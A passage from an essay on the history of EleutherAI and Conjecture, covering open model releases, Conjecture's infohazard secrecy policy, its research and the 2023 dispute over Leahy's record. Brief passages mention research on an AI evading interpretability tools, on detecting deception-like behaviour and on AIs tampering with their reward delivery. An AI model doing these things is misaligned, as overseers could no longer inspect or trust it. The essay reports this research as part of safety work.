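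They also assumed that nobody could stop the technology. The Pile paper called stopping it "incredibly difficult, if not impossible", and accepted that the dataset might bring powerful AI sooner. Leahy still held this view in 2022, when he told the Open Source Initiative that shutting down AI was "neither feasible nor desirable". Much of the case for release rests on this assumption. If dangerous AI is coming regardless, better safety research may justify a release that speeds it up slightly. Such a release would be much harder to justify if governments could stop the technology, because it would leave them less time to act.

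The founders had not decided how capable a model would have to be before they stopped publishing, or what they would do if alignment research fell behind. In 2021 they could leave both questions open because the largest model they could train was still far smaller than GPT-3.

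## Conjecture and its rules for keeping research secret, 2022

EleutherAI made GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model, freely available on 9 February 2022. Black was the first author of the paper describing it. By then he and Leahy, both founders of EleutherAI, had already spent some months working with Gabriel Alfour and a small team on what became Conjecture, which the three announced on 8 April. Conjecture, by contrast, would keep its models and research private unless it specifically decided to publish them.

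Leahy described this as a modest change. Replying to a question under the announcement, he wrote that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and would keep working in the open. The two organisations were separate, and neither would set the other's rules.

### Why they wanted a company

Alfour had designed a programming language and started a French cryptocurrency consultancy. According to a biography in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*, he had long expected AI to speed up technological progress, but using GPT-3 made him worry about catastrophe. He joined EleutherAI's online community to learn more and met Leahy there.

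Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, explains why the founders did not stay at EleutherAI and ask their sponsors for more computing power. They thought alignment needed organisations that could direct money and people in a trustworthy way, which was hard to do with EleutherAI's shifting group of volunteers. This was a major reason for founding a company "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute". The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* also gives frustration with this lack of organisation as one reason Leahy and Black started Conjecture.

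Leahy gave more reasons in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), a question session held the weekend after the announcement. He had wanted at least $10 million to get going quickly. The charities that fund AI safety rarely gave that much to an unproven team, and he found that they attached more conditions than venture capitalists did. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, and its founders kept complete control. Leahy hoped that within five years it could use a billion dollars to run many small research teams in parallel.

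Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, asked why the founders had not joined an existing laboratory. He pointed out that advanced models are expensive to build and that splitting researchers among many organisations makes it harder for them to talk, especially if one is secretive. Leahy answered that the founders had their own research ideas and would have had to compromise on them elsewhere. He wanted good communication channels between laboratories and said he was already trying to set them up.

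Another reader noticed that Conjecture's website called it "an artificial general intelligence company" and asked how rivals would know that it was not racing them. Leahy admitted that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He had no concrete way to prove his intentions beyond stating them and acting on them. Conjecture planned to sell software that ran on its own models, and to keep those models close to the frontier without pushing it forward.

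### Why secrecy became the default

Leahy began his reply under the announcement by saying that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards because its members worked on a public server. He thought they had done an "astoundingly good job" of not pushing every interesting discovery, but that there were limits to how well anyone could contain a finding there.

Publication also cannot be undone, while a researcher who keeps a result private can still publish it later. Leahy wanted people to publish deliberately, and thought that keeping results private by default would give them time to think. He was not trying to make publishing as hard as possible.

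Leahy also thought it almost certain that serious alignment work would turn up ways to make AI more capable. Language models are limited partly because they do not reliably do what people want, so a researcher who fixes this also makes them more useful. He expected some interpretability work to have the same effect. When a reader asked why interpretability tools built for language models would work on more general systems, Leahy said he expected them to, but that explaining why might itself be an infohazard, so he wanted to put the explanation through Conjecture's internal review first. Someone later asked what the review had decided but got no answer in the thread.

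These reasons are compatible with Leahy's defence of EleutherAI. He still believed that the danger of large language models came mainly from people knowing that they were possible and that bigger ones worked better. If so, publishing the weights of a model whose basic method is already known does little damage, while publishing a new method could do a lot, so a person can consistently release GPT-NeoX-20B and keep a faster training method secret. This belief makes it harder to explain why Conjecture, which meant to stay behind the frontier, would also keep its models private by default. Leahy answered that the company would decide each case separately, with advice from outside researchers.

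### The secrecy levels

On 29 July 2022, Conjecture published all of the policy except its computer security arrangements. The policy covered employees, interns and collaborators. It applied only to information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not to embarrassing information.

Conjecture gave five examples of such information. Three were code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two were the fact that Conjecture used a training method somebody else had already published, and the fact that it was even interested in using one. Staff were not to reveal either, because Conjecture reasoned that interest from a serious laboratory draws attention to a method that others might have overlooked. Leahy had earlier made the same point about the GPT-3 paper, which was a much bigger hint.

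The case for limiting who knew a secret inside the company rested on a simple calculation. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and they do so independently, the chance that all of them keep it is

*P* = *p*ⁿ.

If 30 people know a secret and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them keep it is 74%. At 95% reliability the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. If only five people know and each is 95% reliable, the chance is 77%. Assuming that people leak independently is probably too pessimistic, because colleagues who share the same training and habits tend to be careful or careless together. Still, a secret is safer when fewer people know it, which is why Conjecture kept secrets even from its own staff.

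Each project got one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Main restrictions | To make it more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list, possibly including outsiders | Everything related to the project is secret unless the group has agreed to exempt it | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | No papers or forum posts, and no chat messages except in small, protected groups | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree |
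| Public | Everyone | Staff should still use discretion | – |

Conjecture's founders had done most of their earlier work on EleutherAI's Discord server. Under the company's rules, posting in the server's public channels now counted as publication, as did posting on web forums.

Every secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and what they could discuss more freely. Staff were supposed to share sensitive information by talking and avoid writing it down where possible. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn what the secret projects were about, who worked on them or even how many there were. Staff were not to lie, however. If asked directly, they should admit they were following a secrecy policy and explain why it existed.

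Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator", the one person with access to every secret and private project. If he could not do the job, it passed to Alfour, then Black, then a colleague named only as Adam, presumably Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's programme for independent researchers. The coordinator was to settle doubtful cases and give whoever ran the company a full picture of its research. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, in which case the person responsible would lose their job. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge. Conjecture treated honest mistakes differently and asked people to report them quickly.

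Much of the advice was about ordinary life. Conjecture told staff to remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history. It also told them not to share secrets with their romantic partners, because every colleague would then have to trust that partner too. Conjecture recognised that most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another and liked to talk about work, so secrecy could make them lonely and therefore more likely to leak. It considered giving a secret project a confidant who would know the outline but not the technical details.

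### One finding's way through the procedure

A Conjecture researcher studying how language models learn grammar for a public project might notice that one part of the model hardly changes during the first half of training. If a developer could skip that part, training might cost a fifth less.

If a researcher thought her idea would help alignment research and had only a tiny chance of improving capabilities, she could discuss it normally. An idea that would cut the cost of training by a fifth is well beyond that, so she should assume it is dangerous and speak privately to her project leader or to Leahy. They would ask what the idea covers, where she has already written it down, who knows about it and who ought to know. Anybody could ask to start a secret project, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. She, the project leader, an engineer and Leahy would therefore go on an access list,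 and her notes would move to a folder that only they could open.

The next week she meets someone at a conference who describes almost the same trick. She may listen and find out how far they have got, but she can't share her own thoughts, even if they may never meet again. Back in London, she wants a colleague's help with the experiments, so she raises it with the project leader, and the other members can object. If anyone does, Leahy decides. He can also veto the newcomer when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something the others don't.

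Suppose the experiments show that the trick saves nothing. To publish this harmless result, the group must first make the project private, which all four must agree to. To then make it public, every project member must agree again, and the group must consult trusted outsiders, a strong majority of whom must approve. Leahy has an explicit veto at the first step, but not at the second unless he counts as a project member.

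If the trick works, the project stays secret, and by default so does everything she learned about grammar, which might have been useful to safety researchers elsewhere. Conjecture kept whole projects secret rather than individual insights because people can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary. The group could exempt the part about grammar, but only if everyone on the list agreed. That part would then be private rather than secret, and publishing it would still require outside approval.

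Unanimity gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a 90% chance of favouring openness, four people will all favour it 66% of the time, and ten people only 35% of the time. A reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* pointed this out in a comment and called it a minor bug. Sharing a secret with another colleague therefore makes it harder to release deliberately, and also makes a leak more likely.

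Another commenter, from Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought the process would be slow. Outside reviewers could take months over something that should take days, and a busy coordinator would hold up every team that needed an answer. The commenter suggested deadlines, such as a same-day reply on whether someone could share private information with a particular person.

The outside reviewers were also the least finished part of the procedure. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well-known alignment researchers, but was still asking people whether they would serve. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which appears to be a later copy, no longer lists them as possible reviewers but still refers readers to a list of "Trusted Sources". Neither version identifies anyone who had agreed to serve.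 Conjecture also gave no test for deciding what was too dangerous to share, only five examples, and left the rest to the judgement of project leaders and Leahy.

### What Conjecture published

Conjecture published a good deal for a secretive company. Its interpretability team released a long paper on polysemanticity, which is when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, making it hard to interpret. The team proposed studying polytopes instead of neurons. A polytope is, roughly, a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. The team found less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons. A separate post described how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools even if research on them went well.

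Conjecture's best-known publication was "Simulators", by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. It argued that a language model is best understood as something that can simulate many characters and processes, depending on the text it receives. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what GPT-3 itself wants. Conjecture also published essays on why alignment is hard to study, and ran Refine, a programme in which five independent researchers tried to develop new approaches.

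Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Conjecture*, a November retrospective on the company's first eight months, that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They thought the polytope work had been of negligible practical use so far. "Simulators" had taken months and was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. Refine had introduced people to the field but had not produced the radically different ideas it was meant to. They were happier with their engineering and their support for other training programmes in London, but did not count either as direct progress on alignment.

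They blamed the slow research on polishing their work for too long, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassing themselves, rather than on secrecy. They promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", while still holding back infohazards. Conversations with other interpretability researchers had convinced them that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of knowledge worth sharing. EleutherAI's volunteers had worked on much the same principle.

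Outside researchers welcomed the change. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, agreed very strongly with the plan to share small results. Ben Pace of Lightcone had earlier urged the company to publish its ideas so that others could evaluate them. He now said Conjecture was more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected, but he worried that selling products would distract it.

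Some of the company's more influential work came out within a month of the retrospective. One post described sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. This approach later became one of the most common in interpretability. Another post examined the structure of the large tables of weights inside a model. A commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of these two posts. The founders may therefore have judged their interpretability team a few weeks too early. The policy also allowed useful safety research to be published, and that research was useful largely because other people could build on it.

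The anonymous critics rated most of Conjecture's published research as low quality. They found many of its posts hard to understand, although the founders thought they had polished them too much. The critics also complained that the company set too low a bar for publishing. Conjecture was secretive about research it considered dangerous, but its standards of rigour were fairly relaxed.

The policy mostly failed as a model for others. Conjecture had published it partly so that other organisations would adopt something similar, which would also have made it easier for them to exchange secrets. The policy listed functional decision theory among its considerations, a theory on which people should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 copy in 2019 for a related reason, to help establish a norm. By November 2022, Leahy and colleagues knew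 of no other organisation that had publicly committed to a similar policy and only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, the leading companies kept releasing more capable models.

### Could anyone hold Conjecture to it?

Under the policy, the chief executive knew everything, while his staff might know very little. The anonymous critics thought this could stop employees from judging the company's strategy, or even from noticing that they were contributing to AI risk. Employees have sometimes restrained technology companies, as when protests at Google led it to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI project, but they can only protest against projects they know about.

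Conjecture's executives called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They never directly addressed this objection. The best answer, which comes from the policy itself, is that somebody has to see all the projects, or teams will duplicate one another's work and nobody can direct it. Leahy also had to follow the same disclosure rules as everyone else, and Alfour could judge him if he broke them.

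That justifies having one person with a full view, but it is not a good reason to stop at one. The Lightcone commenter recommended letting a second person know every secret, mainly so that Leahy would have someone to discuss the company's overall strategy with. This would have provided a check on Leahy and a way to improve his decisions, and by Conjecture's own formula, it would have added little risk of a leak. Adding a sixth person to a five-person secret, with everyone 99% reliable, lowers the chance of keeping it from about 95% to 94%.

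The critics also argued that Leahy, or a majority of the company's owners, could overturn the policy at any time. The founders held most of the voting shares and investors owned around a third of the company. If Conjecture ran short of money, its owners might prefer selling a profitable product to keeping research secret. Leahy had also changed his mind about releasing models more than once, which added to the critics' doubts.

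Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy, which gave it some legal force. The agreements required employees to keep the company's secrets but did not prevent the company from changing its rules. Conjecture's own commitment rested on its reputation, since it had published the policy to encourage accountability and wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". One defender of the company thought that merely having such a document put it "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic.

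Leahy had discussed the underlying problem in adamShimi's question session, when a reader asked what would keep Conjecture honest if it built a safe AGI first. He said he would irrevocably bind himself to humanity's interests "in a heartbeat" if he could, but that no reliable way to do so existed and most attempts were theatre. He offered his past conduct as evidence and pledged to remain in control of the company. He was right that nothing could guarantee his good behaviour, but partial safeguards were available. The critics suggested transferring voting control to an independent board if AGI seemed imminent or the company grew past a certain size. Such a board could also make bad decisions, but it would have provided a check on Leahy if his intentions changed.

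By 2023 Conjecture had turned to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, and it withheld details of the plan as possible infohazards. The critics' most serious objection was that this made the project hard for outsiders to assess. They proposed that Conjecture show the details to a small group of trusted researchers. The policy already allowed this, because an access list could include outsiders.

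Conjecture answered this charge more fully than the others. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. It offered to debate anyone and to help create a questionnaire about safety plans for every AI organisation to answer. It also said that in August 2022 it had opened its strategy to review by about 15 people who advised on grants and by the team at the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by Bankman-Fried's fortune. It considered this a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone.

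Those conversations may well have been probing, but the people involved were deciding whether to fund the company and had promised confidentiality, and the discussions took place before Conjecture had settled on cognitive emulation. An outsider in 2023 still had to take its promise on trust. The policy itself is even harder to evaluate, because nobody outside could have told whether it prevented a dangerous leak or only buried harmless research. Under Conjecture's rules, outsiders had no need to know even the number of secret projects, but publishing a yearly count of them, with the number it later released, would have carried little risk of helping anyone train a better model.

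## The founders' departure and the dispute over their record, 2023

EleutherAI almost fell apart in 2022. After it released GPT-NeoX-20B in February, most of its leaders took jobs elsewhere, and the volunteers who remained worked mainly on other groups' projects. People wanted to be where the activity was, so more of them drifted away. EleutherAI later called this its "identity crisis" and admitted that members had sometimes wondered whether the group was over.

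Leahy and Black had gone to Conjecture. Gao and Ben Wang, who had helped build GPT-J, joined OpenAI, though Gao still took part in alignment discussions on the server. Stability AI, a London start-up, hired most of the people with experience with image generators. Louis Castricato set up CarperAI to make open models that follow instructions.

### From volunteers to an institute

Biderman eventually concluded, as Leahy had, that EleutherAI was too chaotic to keep its best people. It taught volunteers skills that could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asked them to work for free. Leahy had responded by starting a company. Biderman had offers from language-model companies but wanted to keep working on open-source AI, so she spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit.

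She thought people came to the server because they could watch researchers at work and talk to them, so she first restarted research there. She opened a public channel for her Pythia project, persuaded two well-known contributors to run their own projects on the server, and helped others find money to work for EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI provided what EleutherAI called "critical support".

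EleutherAI announced the new institute in early 2023, with Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit in charge. More than twenty regular contributors were by then doing research full-time. The board included Leahy and Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit had let the group accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI, among others. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also lists the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, who had invested in Conjecture as well.

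The institute also changed what it worked on. By the end of 2022 other developers had published larger models than EleutherAI's, and members felt that "the torch had been passed". They could now do the research they had wanted the models for, such as studying how a model learns and what happens inside it.

Pythia was the biggest early result. EleutherAI released the first version in December 2022, with models ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. Because the set included snapshots from throughout training, researchers could check when a model learned a behaviour and whether larger models learned it sooner. The team first used Pythia to study why models memorise passages of their training text.

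Another project, the tuned lens, shows how a model's guess develops as it processes a passage. A language model works in layers. Each layer *l* produces a long list of numbers, *h*ₗ, and a final step converts the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. An older technique, the logit lens, feeds the list from a middle layer directly into that final step, to find out what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The answers are often garbled because middle layers encode information differently. The tuned lens therefore corrects the list first, replacing *h*ₗ with

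*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ,

where training chooses *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ for each layer so that the early prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. Biderman and two others had started this work in early 2022 and then run out of time for it. Nora Belrose took it over and extended it into research on detecting deception-like behaviour in models.

EleutherAI found other alignment research harder to restart because so many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI. It did begin one project, Alignment-Minetest, which used an open-source game resembling Minecraft and aimed to catch AIs interfering with whatever delivered their rewards in the game. An AI may be able to do this because it is part of its environment, although textbooks usually draw the two as separate boxes, with rewards coming from the environment.

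### A friendly farewell

Leahy and Black formally stepped down when EleutherAI announced the institute. In a farewell on behalf of both, Leahy called EleutherAI "the experience of a lifetime" and handed "full control and responsibility" to his "trusted friends". He explained that AI was advancing rapidly, alignment was far from solved, and he was needed elsewhere. He promised to stay around to give advice. The farewell did not criticise open models.

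EleutherAI was equally warm about Conjecture. In its second history, it joked that Leahy had wanted an organisation where he could legally force employees to cover the walls with pictures of geese and keep infohazards to themselves. It also called the company "a focused, sincere shot at doing whatever it takes to solve alignment".

There was already a real disagreement behind the jokes. In the same history, Belrose wrote that too many people concerned with alignment thought open models and publication were bad for the world, either because they brought AGI closer or because they might put it in the wrong hands. She understood this view but disagreed "pretty strongly", and she valued EleutherAI for being more transparent than any other organisation in the field. Conjecture, which she did not name, had recently published one of the strictest secrecy policies in AI. Leahy was now running Conjecture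 while sitting on the board of EleutherAI, which did its research in public.

### The connection with Stability AI

Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, had been active on EleutherAI's server and recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion, the image generator it released in August 2022, and later StableLM, a language model from April 2023. Stability AI supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and, before the institute existed, directly employed some of EleutherAI's key staff. These details come from the anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which also names Mostaque as a member of the institute's board. EleutherAI's announcement named only Leahy and Raffel as board members but did not say the list was complete.

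In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people who worked on capabilities at Stability AI and those who worked on alignment at Conjecture. This was too simple, because it left out the founder who had gone to OpenAI and everyone who had stayed with Biderman, and EleutherAI itself was by then moving towards interpretability. But it was roughly right about the image researchers, and Mostaque had no obvious reason to embarrass Leahy. Leahy's critics used it effectively four months later.

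### The case against Leahy

The critique appeared on 12 June 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. One author was a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. Much of their post concerned Conjecture's research and management, but they also argued that Leahy's earlier work had made the world less safe.

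They concluded that EleutherAI had "mostly failed at its goals of AI safety" and had instead sped up AI by helping to create Stability AI and Stable Diffusion. While Leahy led the group, they wrote, it had produced little meaningful alignment research and much research that made models more capable. They thought its supporters mainly wanted access to powerful models. CoreWeave, for example, had donated hardware and then used EleutherAI's models in a paid service called GooseAI. They speculated that the need to please such sponsors had made safety a lower priority. They also thought Stability AI would worsen the race to build AGI by adding another company to it, and that publishing its models would make any future moratorium harder to enforce.

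According to the critics, Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, and several other safety researchers had privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

An episode from EleutherAI's own history supports Hendrycks. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI published some image models, which it considered safe to release because they could draw only the kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later a member known as RiversHaveWings got round this limit using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. OpenAI's models turned random noise into a picture in small steps, and at each step the new program adjusted the picture to better match the user's caption, as scored by CLIP. It could therefore attempt almost any subject, and it ran on a free online service. EleutherAI recounted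 this proudly, writing that "the hacker known as EleutherAI had struck again".

Nobody at EleutherAI had to approve the program, and Leahy could hardly have stopped it. He had admitted in 2022 that a public server could contain a risky finding only to a limited extent. Anyone who starts an open group of talented hackers bears some responsibility for what the group makes easier, although the episode doesn't show that the founders' own decisions about language models were reckless.

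### Whether EleutherAI sped up the race

Conjecture's leaders disputed the overall picture but didn't contest the facts about Stability AI. They replied that the critics were "pointing the finger in the wrong direction", since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were openly trying to build superintelligence because they wanted to. The critics agreed that those companies were a bigger problem, and had already written that Conjecture contributed far less to race dynamics than OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison with those companies doesn't settle whether EleutherAI did any harm.

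A commenter on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* raised a better objection by asking why more competitors should mean faster progress. Much of the twentieth century's progress in information technology came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a monopoly. Training a leading model is expensive, so more companies might mean less investment for each, and free models might lower the profits investors could expect. The commenter did not know which view the evidence supported and wanted someone to justify the assumption.

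The critics did not answer this in the thread. The argument about money looks weaker now. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* describes corporations and venture capitalists putting billions of dollars into AI, so a shortage of funds does not seem to have held the leading companies back. This isn't evidence that Stability AI sped them up, and the critics themselves noted that Stability AI had made few algorithmic advances.

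Their fear of another AGI company has not come true either. Mostaque left in March 2024, after what *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz, 2024) described as a staff exodus. When Stability AI (2026) announced $76 million of new investment in August 2026, with three big record companies among its backers, it presented itself as a maker of tools for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment. Nobody could have known this in 2023, so the critics were reasonable to worry, but the harm they were most specific about has turned out to be small.

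EleutherAI probably affected access to AI more than the pace of frontier progress. CarperAI, which described itself as a lab within EleutherAI, planned to publish a large model trained to follow human instructions. It would use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI already had models like this, so CarperAI was helping others catch up. The technique is also one of the main ways to make a model do what people want, so it is hard to count as purely harmful or purely safe.

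Purohit told The NonProfit Times that researchers at other laboratories now found it easier to persuade their executives to publish models, because the executives had seen the good publicity EleutherAI got. He meant this as praise. But Leahy had defended EleutherAI's releases partly on the grounds that others would soon build and publish such models anyway. If Purohit is right, some laboratories published their models because EleutherAI had gone first, so the later open models are weaker evidence for Leahy's argument than they seem.

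EleutherAI has also trained people who went on to work at leading AI companies. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had poached her staff and tripled or quadrupled their pay. Some of them may do safety work there, as Gao did. Still, these companies have probably gained more from EleutherAI's people than from its models, which always lagged behind the companies' own.

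### What safety researchers gained

The critics accepted that EleutherAI's models had made some valuable safety research possible. They mentioned GPT-J, which Jacob Steinhardt's academic group used widely. GPT-J also featured in ROME, in which David Bau's laboratory edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

ROME shows why researchers wanted the weights. The team gave a model a sentence about a famous subject and scrambled its internal representation of the subject's name, so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to particular layers in the middle of the model, and by changing the weights in one of those layers the team could replace the fact with a false one. But the team also ran the experiments on GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019,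 so they could have developed the method without EleutherAI. GPT-J let them test it on a model four times as large.

Pythia is stronger evidence because it gave researchers something they could not easily get elsewhere, a family of models with a full record of their training. Two papers cited it within a week of its release, and a dozen people wrote to EleutherAI about it, but nobody had made a serious request for the snapshots from GPT-NeoX-20B's training. Pythia's largest model was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, so in this case careful design seems to have mattered more to researchers than size. This fits the institute's change of direction better than it fits the original plan, in which the founders hoped to match GPT-3 so that people could study abilities found only in very large models.

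The charge that EleutherAI mostly failed at safety is therefore about half right. EleutherAI produced little alignment research while Leahy was in charge, and it more or less concedes this in its second history, which describes interpretability and alignment as the work it was finally free to do. But EleutherAI had mainly set out to help other people do safety research, which a count of its own papers doesn't measure. Pythia and the tuned lens both began in early 2022, before Leahy formally stepped down, although Biderman and Belrose did far more than he did to turn them into results.

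The critics also suggested that, as a compromise, EleutherAI could have released its models in stages, starting with vetted researchers, to show support for careful publication. The drawback would have been small, since unaffiliated researchers would have waited only a few months longer. Leahy was well placed to propose this because he had withheld his GPT-2 replica in 2019 to support a norm of careful publication.

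EleutherAI does not seem to have replied officially. One LessWrong commenter, who had known some of Conjecture's founders in EleutherAI's early days and considered Leahy a friend, shared some of the frustration with Conjecture's research but found the attack on Leahy's character unconvincing. The commenter did not discuss whether EleutherAI had sped up AI. Belrose's defence of openness, written months earlier, is probably the closest thing to a reply from EleutherAI's side.

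### Whether he had good reasons to change his mind

The critics treated Leahy's changes of position as a reason to distrust him, but several readers objected. One said that changing your mind in response to new evidence is plainly good, and that attacking people for it discourages them from doing so in public. Another pointed out that organisations often reverse their policies, as OpenAI had done when it stopped publishing its models, and thought Leahy had at least moved in the right direction. A third did not know whether Leahy had changed his mind or had never been sure.

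The critics answered that they objected to Leahy going from one confident extreme to the other "without any substantial new evidence" and with little public explanation, not to people learning from evidence. Their charitable explanation was that he tends to sound more certain than he is. Their cynical one was that he supported openness while it brought him money and admiration at EleutherAI, then secrecy once he worked among more cautious people.

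The cynical reading, that he simply told people what they wanted to hear, does not fit his record very well. In April 2022, he defended EleutherAI's releases to alignment researchers who might have preferred an apology. Later that year, he told the Open Source Initiative, whose audience presumably favored openness, that he strongly disagreed with groups that wanted to publish everything. The critics also exaggerated how extreme his earlier position was, because EleutherAI had never promised to release everything.

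Their argument about the lack of new evidence was stronger, at least for 2022. Leahy's main reasons for secrecy at Conjecture were that publication is irreversible and that alignment research can reveal ways to make AI more capable. Both were just as true in 2021. He had learned from experience how hard it was to contain findings on a public server, which is some evidence, but he did not point to any event that had changed his view.

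Conjecture hinted at one in its reply, which described EleutherAI's releases as "small open source models (pre-Chinchilla)". Chinchilla was a DeepMind model from March 2022. The research behind it found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, and that the best results from a given amount of computing required about 20 tokens of text per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. EleutherAI's volunteers had come across the same effect by chance just before DeepMind published it. They had planned to stop training GPT-NeoX-20B after about 300 billion tokens, but saw that it was still improving and continued to 400 billion, or 20 per parameter.

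Chinchilla is unlikely to have changed Leahy's mind about releases. He announced Conjecture's secrecy after months of preparation, and only days after DeepMind's paper came out. Chinchilla would have been a good reason for more caution, because it meant that a small model could be much more capable than its size suggested and that a limit based on size alone no longer offered much protection. But Conjecture mentioned this only in passing, to excuse the earlier releases.

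Leahy's expected timelines explain little about why he changed his position on releasing models. He thought AGI might come soon, said in 2022 that he might have funded Conjecture differently if he had expected it later, and gave the speed of progress as a reason for leaving EleutherAI. But he does not seem to have justified any of these changes by saying that AGI was closer than he had thought. The table therefore lists how capable the models were or what others would release anyway as the reason for most of them, and neither for some.

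| Date | Leahy's position on release | Which premise moved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2019 | Promises to publish his GPT-2 replica | None yet. He assumes that others can make a copy anyway |
| 13 June 2019 | Withholds the largest version | What others would release. He now thinks his own restraint could influence them |
| 13 November 2019 | Publishes it | What others would release. OpenAI has just published the original |
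| July 2020 to June 2021 | Helps to build open models like GPT-3 and argues for publishing them, but would keep a quadrillion-parameter model private | What others would release, because the GPT-3 paper has shown them the way. By 2021 also capability, because GPT-3 has caused no catastrophe in a year |
| April 2022 | Says EleutherAI would not release a model that beat the state of the art or was larger than any before it | Possibly capability, since this limit is far lower than the one from 2021. He presents it as existing policy |
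| April to July 2022 | Keeps Conjecture's models and research private by default, while defending EleutherAI's releases | None clearly. He is now worried about new findings, where before he was defending models built with known methods |
| Early 2023 | Leaves EleutherAI's leadership but joins the board of an institute that still publishes its models | None. He cites rapid progress as a reason to work elsewhere |
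| June 2023 | Conjecture, which he runs, says OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, even though its weights were private | Probably capability, since GPT-4 was far stronger than anything EleutherAI had published |

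## How Conjecture's leaders came to call for a halt, 2023

In 2022 Leahy still thought that shutting down AI was impossible and undesirable, but by June 2023 he wanted governments to do it. "Just shut this shit down," he told Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023).

Leahy already feared AI in 2022. He called for a halt in 2023 partly because he had come to think that people could stop AI. Conjecture did little policy work when it started, but by mid-2023 Leahy spent much of his time talking to policymakers and journalists. He thought that most ordinary people would want the race to AGI shut down once someone explained it to them, and that governments wanted to act.

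Conjecture could keep its own discoveries private, but it could not stop OpenAI from making the same ones, and hardly anyone had copied its secrecy policy. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published on 15 February 2023, Conjecture asked everyone else to be as cautious as it was. It argued that anybody who saw more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI would lead to catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress as "obviously bad". They would need much better evidence than people usually offered before doing it for the sake of safety.

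The leading companies were free to ignore this advice. The case for making them stop rested on four further claims: that powerful AI was near, that nobody could control it, that the companies' safety work did not change this, and that they were building it by choice.

### Powerful AI is near

Alfour and Miotti set out most of the argument in Conjecture's *AGI in sight* on 18 February 2023. They saw a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, and expected a serious effort to overcome any obstacle they could think of within about six months. They invited readers who knew of a harder obstacle to say so without describing it, presumably to avoid telling AI companies what to work on. This made the claim hard to test, since nobody could examine a counterexample in public.

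Leahy's own forecast was simpler in that he expected each two-year period to bring at least as much progress as the one before, and he asked doubters to explain why it would stop. Greenberg pointed out that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Leahy replied that such reasoning works every year until the one that matters, like a turkey's trust in the farmer before Thanksgiving. He was right that past false alarms don't disprove a new danger, but they aren't evidence for one either, so his forecast depended on the trend continuing.

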